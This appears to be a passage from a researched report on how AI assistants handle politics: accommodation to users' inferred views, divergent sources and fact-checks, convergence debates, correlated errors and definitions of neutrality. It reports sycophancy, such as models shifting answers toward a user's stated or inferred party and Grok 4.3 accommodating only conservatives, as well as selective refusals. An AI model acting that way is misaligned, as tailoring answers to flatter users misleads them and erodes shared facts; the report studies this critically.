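The analysis is preliminary, and the project warns that its figures may change. It also measures only the effect of memory. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and general location. Any accommodation based on those would appear in answers both with and without memory, so the comparison would not detect it.

### Assistants that answer some users and not others

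Timoneda found much larger differences in an audit of 7,500 scripted conversations. Each user chatted about a topic, revealed an assigned view, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the systems' positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

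| System | Share of abortion answers that were refusals | Range of average positions across users | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average | Selective abstainer |
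| Gemma 4 | 100% | None taken | Abstainer |

An engager takes a position for most users and adjusts it to suit them. A conditional engager seldom takes a position, but when it does, the position depends on the user. An abstainer, such as Google's Gemma, declines to take a position for any user. Claude was a selective abstainer because it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda also describes a fixed-position type, which gives nearly all users the same answer.

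A test that scored refusals as neutral would place most of these systems near the center and miss the differences between them. It would also miss anything the systems said before users asked for their position. While users were still explaining their views on abortion, DeepSeek's replies had moved to 2.92 on the scale with strongly conservative users, compared with 6.91 with strongly liberal users. When users then asked for its position, DeepSeek usually declined to take one.

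The result for GPT-5.5 is the most reliable because the model took a position in more than 90% of its answers. Claude's result rests on only 65 answers and Grok's on only 122, and the answers a system gives may differ systematically from those it would have given had it not refused.

The topic mattered as much as the system. All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to accommodate users. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it. On climate change, four systems gave skeptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Gemma declined to answer skeptics about half the time. Grok's score for agreement with the scientific consensus was 9.64 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user and 6.78 for strong skeptics. Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control depended on what the user had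 said about abortion.

Accommodation can change between versions of an assistant. In February 2026, Grok 3 gave liberal answers on abortion to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, Grok's average score moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test of its average lean would have shown little of this change.

Some evidence comes from outside American politics. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek became willing to engage, Claude refused nearly everyone, and Grok leaned against independence whatever the user thought. La Banca reports for the news agency Agência FAPESP that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found that models told a user's political views tended to mirror them.

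### Users who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play five political personas, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The personas never stated their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

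That range is hard to interpret as a rate of accommodation. The personas had instructions to persuade the chatbot, and each ended the conversation with a code word when it judged it had succeeded. A chatbot might also endorse some of their opinions to anyone. For example, the centrist persona believed that vaccines are broadly safe, and the mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure and transparent.

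The questions after the arguments are more informative because every persona asked them in the same words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said no in about 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative persona and over 85% of its answers to the centrist and liberal ones. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to nearly everyone.

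The chatbots' recommendations also followed political stereotypes. About 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants went to the most left-wing of the five personas, compared with 20% under an equal split.

Bisbee and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with older ChatGPT models. They excluded requests for partisan writing, since ChatGPT would only be following instructions if it gave a slanted answer. They scored the user's vocabulary and ChatGPT's from −1 for entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to 1 for entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". For each additional point in the user's score, ChatGPT's rose by 0.32.

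Much of this may still be the ordinary way people pick up each other's words in conversation. When the same user chose different vocabulary in different conversations, ChatGPT's vocabulary changed too, by even more (0.42). It seems to have been following the wording of each conversation rather than a fixed impression of the user's politics.

### What happens when users name their party

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, told models the user's politics outright. They gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew questions, and collected 30,990 responses. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or with the same sentence for a progressive Democrat.

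For the 500 Pew survey questions that divided the parties most, the researchers checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77%, depending on the model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. One explanation is that the models already leaned left and had little room to move further left. Consistent with this, the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative user and least for a progressive one.

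Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this pattern also counts against the idea that the models simply treated the label as an instruction to answer like a conservative. That argument is weak, because if all six models had followed such an instruction and ended up in the same place, those that started furthest left would still have moved furthest. The researchers accept that instruction-following probably contributed.

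The eightfold difference may depend on the test. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, which left room to move in either direction. Its average rose by 1.61 points for users at the liberal end and fell by 1.97 for those at the conservative end, a nearly symmetrical shift.

### Why real accounts show smaller shifts

Scripted users' political views are easier to infer than those of real users. Bisbee and colleagues note that their personas expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, and they treat their estimates as an upper bound. In a study described by MIT News, models inferred real users' beliefs, and the users judged the inferences about their political views accurate about half the time.

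Mistakes of this kind shrink the average shift. Suppose an assistant moves its answers by a third of a standard deviation toward whatever politics it infers, and that it infers the right party for half its users, the wrong party for 20% and no party for the rest. The average shift toward users' actual party would be 0.10 standard deviations, the same as in the Princeton audit. The one-third and the 20% are invented, but the example shows that a small average shift doesn't rule out a substantial one for users whose politics the assistant infers correctly.

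Real accounts may also contain little political information, because people mostly ask assistants about other things and ChatGPT doesn't save everything they say. A scripted user, by contrast, states a political view in the same conversation, just before asking the question.

The tests also called for different kinds of answers. Timoneda's users pressed for a direct opinion, and Törnberg and Schimmel's models had to pick from a list. The Princeton participants asked questions that ChatGPT could answer mostly with facts, such as where the candidates stood on corruption. They also used the ordinary ChatGPT product, with its standing instructions, while the other two studies accessed the commercial models through developer interfaces.

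The Princeton audit is therefore the best guide to how memory affects the answers a typical ChatGPT user gets. The scripted audits are more useful for estimating what a committed partisan might get after a long political conversation. They also show what more users could get if assistants became better at inferring their politics.

### What a default lean measures

Most tests of political lean include no information about the user, but the model may still infer who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely person behind a bare test question, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative.

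A lean measured this way may therefore partly reflect the model's inference about who is asking. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but the experiment gives this one some support. Telling the models that the user was an academic auditor hardly changed their answers, as one would expect if they had already inferred a similar user.

People who reveal nothing about their politics probably still get left-leaning answers from these models. On the 30 most partisan questions, describing the user as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as describing them as a conservative Republican. Describing the user as a student made practically no difference. A model's default score is much less useful for predicting how it will answer someone it knows is conservative.

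A better audit would report both a model's default political lean and how much that lean varies between users. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by changing only how the model answers researchers.

### Separate answers without separate brands

Even if every American used only ChatGPT, Democrats and Republicans could still read different accounts of the same election. Accommodation could also replace sorting across brands by removing a reason to switch. A conservative who dislikes an assistant's default answer on abortion might leave, but GPT-5.5 moved close to the middle of the scale for such users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that models face less pressure to split along party lines if one model can adapt to both parties. Models vary in how well they adapt. In that study, party labels changed Mistral-7B's answers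 on about 19% to 24% of test questions, but changed the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers on only 3% to 4%.

For now, accommodation is probably too weak to keep many people from switching. A shift of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale is unlikely to satisfy someone who finds ChatGPT's answers offensive. It also comes too late to affect first impressions, because a new user has no saved memories and gets something close to the default answer. Once ChatGPT has saved memories that reflect a user's politics, though, a competitor would start without them, and its first answers might seem more biased by comparison.

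Accommodating users' views can also encourage sorting if an assistant does it more for one side. Grok 4.3 took strongly conservative positions on abortion with conservatives but did not take liberal ones with liberals. An assistant that does this gives conservatives another reason to stay and liberals another reason to leave.

Users are unlikely to notice any of this, because each sees only their own answers. An answer adjusted toward a user's views may even look more neutral to them. In interviews described by the Columbia Journalism Review, all twenty participants said they preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. If the AI had adjusted its answers to some participants' politics, they would have had no obvious way to tell.

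When Timoneda checked in July 2026, the companies' published rules did not cover how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. OpenAI's description of how its models should behave ruled out having an agenda, and Anthropic's account of its even-handedness test covered requests from opposite political sides.

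## Whether assistants preserve shared facts

People who get different answers from their assistants can still share factual ground, meaning facts and ways of checking them that both sides accept. A liberal and a conservative can accept the same figures on wrongful convictions and still disagree about the death penalty because their values differ. To keep that shared ground when new factual disputes come up, they also need a source they both trust to settle them, such as a court record or a statistics office.

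### Two towns with different assistants

Suppose two neighboring towns, Easton and Weston, share a police force and have to decide together whether to expand it. Over the past year, burglaries in the area fell from 400 to 300 and assaults rose from 50 to 60. Everyone in Easton uses an assistant that stresses burglaries when asked about crime, and everyone in Weston uses one that stresses assaults. Both assistants give both figures correctly to anyone who asks.

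The assistants do not disagree about any fact. But people in Weston, who have heard only about assaults, may conclude that the total number of crimes has risen, when it has fallen from 450 to 360. People in Easton may not know that assaults are up. People in each town may also suspect those in the other of dishonesty, because the other town's main argument is a figure they have never heard.

This damage is fairly easy to repair. At a joint meeting, someone from Easton can cite the burglary figures, and people from Weston can confirm them with their own assistant. If Weston's assistant gave figures showing that burglaries had risen, the towns would have to consult police records, which would help only if both trusted the police. The towns could also lose this shared way to settle disputes even if their assistants agreed on the facts, if each town dismissed the other assistant's answers.

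### From different assistants to different facts

Even if Republicans and Democrats came to use different assistants, the argument that this would break up shared facts depends on four further claims:

1. The assistants draw on different sources.
2. They therefore contradict each other about checkable facts, in ways that follow party lines.
3. Users believe their own assistant.
4. Users seldom come across a referee that could correct it.

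Researchers can test these claims now, before any large-scale sorting happens.

Assistants draw on different sources. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days up to the November election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when answering the same question on the same day.

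The models also emphasized different things, much as the two towns' assistants do. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to candidates' own sites. Claude hardly ever cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini barely searched for polls. A Claude user might therefore learn who was ahead, while a GPT user might learn what the candidates wanted to do.

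Models can draw on different sources and still give the same facts. If 100 web pages describe a race accurately and two models each pick 10 of them at random, they will share only one page on average. The news outlets the models used most were also all mainstream: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok. A conservative who switched to Grok to avoid the mainstream press would still have received answers that relied on it, at least for questions that did not require choosing a candidate.

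However, assistants may share sources that one party doesn't accept. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined the news sources cited by search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Right-leaning outlets made up at most 1.2% of these sources, and left-leaning outlets between 14.5% and 26.3%. Most of the rest were centrist. A conservative who distrusts the cited outlets might reject a fact even if every assistant reported it.

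Assistants also cite partisan sources without saying that they are partisan. Political groups have set up websites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 of these websites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but these figures are rough because each chatbot gave only 24 answers.

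Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. The two shares add up to the total share of answers that cited these sites, so no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard built the test around these sites, so they probably appear less often in answers to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

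One explanation for weak sources, from the newsletter Anchor Change, is that several major news organizations block AI companies from collecting their articles, so models searching for current political information find more material from sources that don't. This affects all assistants, so switching between them would not solve the problem.

### How often assistants contradict each other

The most direct test of whether assistants disagree about facts is to compare their verdicts on the same claim. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the rest. Excluding those milder disagreements, their verdicts were opposite on about 21% of the remaining posts.

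Wack and Warren got a similar result with requests from early 2026. They asked a Perplexity model about posts that Grok had already judged. Among the claims the Perplexity model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

A contradiction on about one claim in five may not mean a serious loss of shared facts, because professional fact-checkers also disagree. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, with Perplexity 57.7% and with Grok 54.5%. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from posts that are hard to judge. The contradictions also show little sign of following party lines, since both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate.

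Grok's answers often lacked a source that users could check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. If two people get opposite verdicts without sources, they can't compare the evidence behind them.

Grok's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, cites sources that are less reliable than Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two using Wikipedia editors' ratings of common sources. Sources that the editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with about 12.6% of Wikipedia's. Generally unreliable sources made up 5.4%, compared with about 2.9%. Grokipedia cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted in 5.5% of its articles, nine times the rate for Wikipedia.

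Grokipedia's supporters could fairly object to relying only on ratings by Wikipedia's editors, whose judgment they distrust, but the study also used outside ratings of source quality. Vlahos and colleagues report that earlier research also found poorer citations in Grokipedia, especially in political and controversial articles. The two encyclopedias therefore differ most on the subjects where people most need a shared source to settle disagreements.

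### A referee built for people who disagree

X already has a fact-checking system, Community Notes, designed to be shared by users who disagree. Users write corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. But the system covers few of the posts that users have doubts about. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify had a displayed note.

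Grok can also tell users that a post is accurate, whereas X doesn't display Community Notes that do this, however helpful people find them. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. People lose shared facts as much by doubting true claims as by believing false ones, and an assistant can help in both cases.

A note on Community Notes needs approval from people who disagree with each other. The concern is that Grok, whose replies need nobody's approval, may replace Community Notes. The news outlet Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell short of that estimate.

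AI can also work within such a system. Indicator estimates that by early 2026, AI tools were writing about 18% of the notes that users had rated helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested AI notes on X, written with a prompt to seek approval from people with different viewpoints. Here a model writes the correction, but people from both sides still decide whether to display it.

### The argument that assistants bring people together

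Some writers expect AI assistants to restore shared facts. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that they will undo some of the damage done by social media. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he builds on Dylan Matthews's description of language models as an "epistemically converging" technology, one that pulls people's pictures of reality closer together. Social media gave more influence to popular opinion at the expense of experts, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in Williams's words, as quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

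The argument has some support. Models learn from much of the same text, and a company that sells accuracy loses customers if its assistant repeats nonsense. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots pushed back on election conspiracy theories, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found the same tendency in older chatbots, with one clear exception. The "Fun Mode" of Grok-2 Mini often presented both sides of conspiracy theories and made light of them. A company can therefore build an assistant that does not converge with the others, though most have not done so.

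#### The *Financial Times* analysis

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested whether chatbots moderate people's views. According to Hvylya, each chatbot talked with simulated users about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Half of these users had no political background, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch assigned each simulated user to a chatbot using YouGov data on which platforms each party's supporters prefer.

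Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reports that Grok nudged users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left by similar amounts. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions on average, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. The Grok result conflicts with the blind ratings in *AI's Political Architecture*, where Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-leaning, but those ratings covered 2025 models and different questions.

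James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the simulated users were language models. He also objects to how Burn-Murdoch calculated their new opinions, as an average of each user's first position (weighted 80%) and the chatbot's answer (weighted 20%). Burn-Murdoch justified these weights with a study of models instructed to persuade people, and Rosen-Birch argues that it doesn't support a 20% shift in ordinary conversations.

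Under this formula, a chatbot less extreme than the user always moderates that user. For example, on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), a user at 1 who consults a center-right chatbot at 0.2 ends up at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. The analysis is therefore decent evidence that chatbots' answers are moderate, but not that real people become more moderate after reading them.

Rosen-Birch also says Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. This objection is weaker, since half the simulated users had political personas. Under the formula, a chatbot that moved halfway toward the user would answer at 0.6, and the user would end up at 0.92. Sycophancy would weaken the pull toward the center, but it would reverse the pull only if the chatbot took a more extreme position than the user.

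The same formula shows how sorting would affect convergence. Suppose the average conservative is at 0.5 and the average liberal at −0.5. If both use the same assistant and get the same answers, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.80. If conservatives use an assistant that answers at 0.2 and liberals use one that answers at −0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.88. Sorting between moderate assistants would reduce convergence but not eliminate it.

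#### Conversations with real people

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups.

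Their results support part of the convergence argument. The conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, and the six models did not differ significantly in their effects. People who chose Grok would therefore have changed their minds in much the same way as people who chose GPT.

But the parties did not move closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average. After conversations with the models, the gap was 0.03 points wider, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The proposals covered taxes, energy, voting and chatbots but not immigration, so the results may not apply to the most divisive subjects. Still, this experiment is better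 evidence than the *Financial Times* simulation for predicting how real users will react.

The convergence could also weaken if companies change what they reward. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel point out that OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026 and that a company funded by advertising profits from keeping people on its product. They argue that this incentive will favor flattery, even if advertisers never influence an answer. They also note that the chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories had instructions to challenge people. They base their prediction on the history of social media and offer no evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's political answers.

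### Fact-checks from a bot with visible politics

If users sort, shared facts will depend partly on whether people accept corrections from an assistant with obvious politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot. The left bot used outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right bot used ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot had instructions to convey its side's principles, and colored labels showed the political leaning of every source it cited.

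Participants used both bots in the first study and chose one in the second. They rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, using both bots | Average change in trust, using a chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
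| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made little difference. Participants lowered their trust in false headlines by about as much whether they saw the bot as a political ally or an opponent. The main exception was that a bot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in true headlines favoring the other side less than a bot they saw as closer.

This is good for shared facts if the bots are accurate, and they mostly were. The left bot was right about 88% to 91% of headlines and the right bot about 80% to 91%, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true. But although the bots had different politics and news sources, He and colleagues had told both to cite at least one fact-checking source, such as Snopes, whenever possible. A company that sells a partisan assistant has no obligation to require this, and the table shows that wrong verdicts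 also change people's minds.

The result also seems to conflict with the experiment in which reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines once participants knew Grok had written them. Reputation may explain the difference, because people already had opinions about Grok and Musk, but nobody had heard of the bots in He and colleagues' study.

### Whether a partisan assistant could correct its own side

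A conservative assistant might be better than a neutral one at correcting conservatives. When it rejects a claim that helps Republicans, users can't easily dismiss the correction as liberal bias. But an assistant that favors its own side will reject such claims less often.

Suppose a conservative is 70% sure of a false claim that helps Republicans. A neutral assistant gives the right verdict 90% of the time. A conservative assistant rejects only 60% of false claims of this kind and 2% of true ones. If the neutral assistant rejects the claim, the user's confidence should fall to 21%. If the conservative assistant rejects it, confidence should fall to 7%, because that assistant rarely rejects true claims that help its side. But 40% of the time, the conservative assistant will endorse the false claim and raise the user's confidence to 85%. On average, the user ends up 28% sure after asking the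 neutral assistant and 38% sure after asking the conservative one.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a partisan assistant's corrections can be more convincing and still do less good overall. A partisan assistant could do better if the user won't believe the neutral one, and accusations of bias did reduce ChatGPT's persuasiveness by about a quarter. It could also do better if it were equally accurate, but the advantage would probably be small, since He and colleagues found that a bot on the participant's side was no better at reducing trust in false headlines.

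*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot departs from its party's expected position. In a 2×2 experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other, on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares each group with participants who talked to an agreeing member of their own party.

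| Chatbot's role | Difference in affective polarization | Difference in satisfaction (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

Conversations that broke expectations, with an agreeing opponent or a disagreeing ally, reduced polarization. An agreeing opponent made people warmer toward the other party, while a disagreeing ally mainly made them cooler toward their own. The reduction from a disagreeing opponent is less certain, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

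The experiment offers little support for using partisan assistants to correct their own side. None of the conversations detectably moderated or hardened participants' views on the issue, and among Republicans, the disagreeing ally had no significant effect on polarization. Most of the effects had disappeared a month later. Participants liked disagreement least when it came from their own side, so a company selling a partisan assistant would have a commercial reason to keep it from disagreeing with users. But the conversations were about opinions, and people may react differently when an ally corrects a figure.

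Chatbots can correct people's factual beliefs about what the other side thinks, which matter a good deal for politics. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats underestimated how much Republicans care about environmentally friendly consumption by about 1.5 standard deviations. After participants from both parties spent ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, their estimates were on average 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The chatbot exaggerated the parties' positions, but its portrayal of Republicans was still more accurate than Democrats' earlier beliefs. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, but in a follow-up experiment with Democrats, most of this effect faded within a week.

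### Errors that everyone shares

If everyone relied on one assistant, people would not get contradictory answers from rival products, but they would all be exposed to the same mistakes. These are common. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of responses could have meaningfully misled a voter. In two of them, Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, a day late. If everyone had used Muse Spark, voters who got that answer could not have caught the error by checking another assistant.

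Independent assistants protect users because their mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose two assistants each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions, and they will disagree on 9.5%, which gives users a reason to look further. If they make the same errors, both will be wrong on 5% and they will never disagree.

Competing brands may provide less of this protection than they seem to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, were trained on human feedback in similar ways, and have similar designs.

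Under a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.78, three assistants from different companies would be equivalent to about 1.2.

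That figure probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary facts. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Questions about the past don't have this source of shared error. Grok and Perplexity also contradicted each other often enough on X to show that they don't always make the same mistakes.

Individual users have little reason to protect this diversity. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each person who uses it but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgments would. Similarly, each user does best by choosing the most accurate assistant, but if everyone chooses the same one, fewer people will notice when it is wrong.

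Assistants can also share errors because they rely on the same fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. When GPT models could search the web, 44% to 59% of their responses linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. A fact-checker's mistake could therefore pass directly into an assistant's answer, although such links were unusually likely in this test because PolitiFact had covered every claim.

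People who use different assistants can also settle disputes by checking public records, but those records can disappear. Tech Policy Press reports that many of the broken links chatbots gave Brennan Center researchers led to government sources, and that the Trump administration has removed various publications on election security. A user who needs one of those publications may not find it by switching assistants.

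## What neutrality could mean as a training target

An assistant can be a shared source of facts only if people on both political sides are willing to use it. A developer who wants to build such an assistant needs an alignment target, which is the standard of behavior the developer trains it to meet. "Be politically neutral" is too vague to be a target because people mean at least five different things by it, and an answer that is neutral in one sense can fail in another.

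Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be perfectly neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a related argument by the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible, since even schools that take no side influence which beliefs thrive. But a developer can still choose the more neutral of two answers. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and describe eight ways to approximate it.

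### Five definitions

1. Abstention means that the assistant takes no position. Fisher and colleagues write outright refusal as M(x) = ∅, where M(x) is what the model M returns for the question x.
2. Equal treatment of mirrored requests means that two users who ask for the same help from opposite political sides get help of equal quality.
3. No perceived slant means that a representative sample of readers, on average, places the answer midway between left and right.
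4. Inclusion of all reasonable views means that the answer presents every view that counts as reasonable.
5. Maximum equal approval means that the best answer is the one with the highest approval that opposing sides give equally.

Abstention can range from silence to a full account of both sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* counts a two-sided answer that endorses neither view as a refusal, but such an answer could score very well on inclusion or approval. In this section, abstention means withholding substantive information as well as an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told only that schools serve children aged 5 to 18.

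An assistant that treats mirrored requests equally can still accommodate its users, because equal treatment concerns what users ask for and not who they are. Fisher and colleagues have a separate rule against accommodation, uniform neutrality, which requires the answer to stay about the same whatever information the model has about the user. An assistant can follow this rule and still lean strongly, as long as everyone gets the same slanted answer.

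The fourth definition depends on what "reasonable" means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The paper calls the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, and calls a model that presents the whole set "Overton-pluralistic".

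### Three test questions

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same questions. Whether abortion should be legal depends mainly on values. Whether the 2020 US presidential election was stolen is a factual question with a settled answer, because courts, recounts and audits found no fraud large enough to change the result. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is also a factual question, but economists disagree, and the answer depends on the size of the increase and on local wages.

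| Standard | Should abortion be legal? | Was the 2020 election stolen? | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | No answer | No answer, although there is a correct one | No answer, although evidence exists |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Equally good essays for and against | Equally good essays for a true claim and a false one | Equally good essays, each with some real evidence |
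| No perceived slant | An answer that readers place in the middle | Possibly a hedge, if "no" strikes many readers as left-wing | An answer that seems to favor neither employers nor workers |
| All reasonable views | Legal in all, most, few or no cases | "No" alone, or both views, depending on how one reads the definition | Estimates from little or no loss to large losses |
| Maximum equal approval | Probably the case for each side | A hedge or a well-explained "no", depending on what readers accept | Whichever summary both sides like best |

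On abortion, one answer that fairly presents both sides could satisfy every standard except abstention. The other standards still differ on how much to include. Many people think abortion should be legal only in some circumstances, and an answer that must cover all reasonable views has to include theirs. Under maximum equal approval, a developer might leave those views out if readers prefer a shorter answer.

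The election question is much harder. Under equal treatment, an assistant would pass if it wrote equally forceful essays claiming and denying fraud, and fail if it declined to argue for the false claim. A tester can avoid this by using only pairs in which both sides are defensible, but then the tester's judgment determines what counts as neutral. The definition of a reasonable answer has a similar problem, because many Americans believe the fraud claim, which could make it reasonable even though the evidence conclusively contradicts it. Sorensen and colleagues introduce reasonable answers for questions that have no single established correct answer, so it makes sense to look for a correct answer first.

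The minimum wage question best shows the problem with abstention. A voter deciding on a ballot measure needs to know what economists have found and why they disagree, and an assistant that declines to answer explains neither. Abstention can also be selective. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

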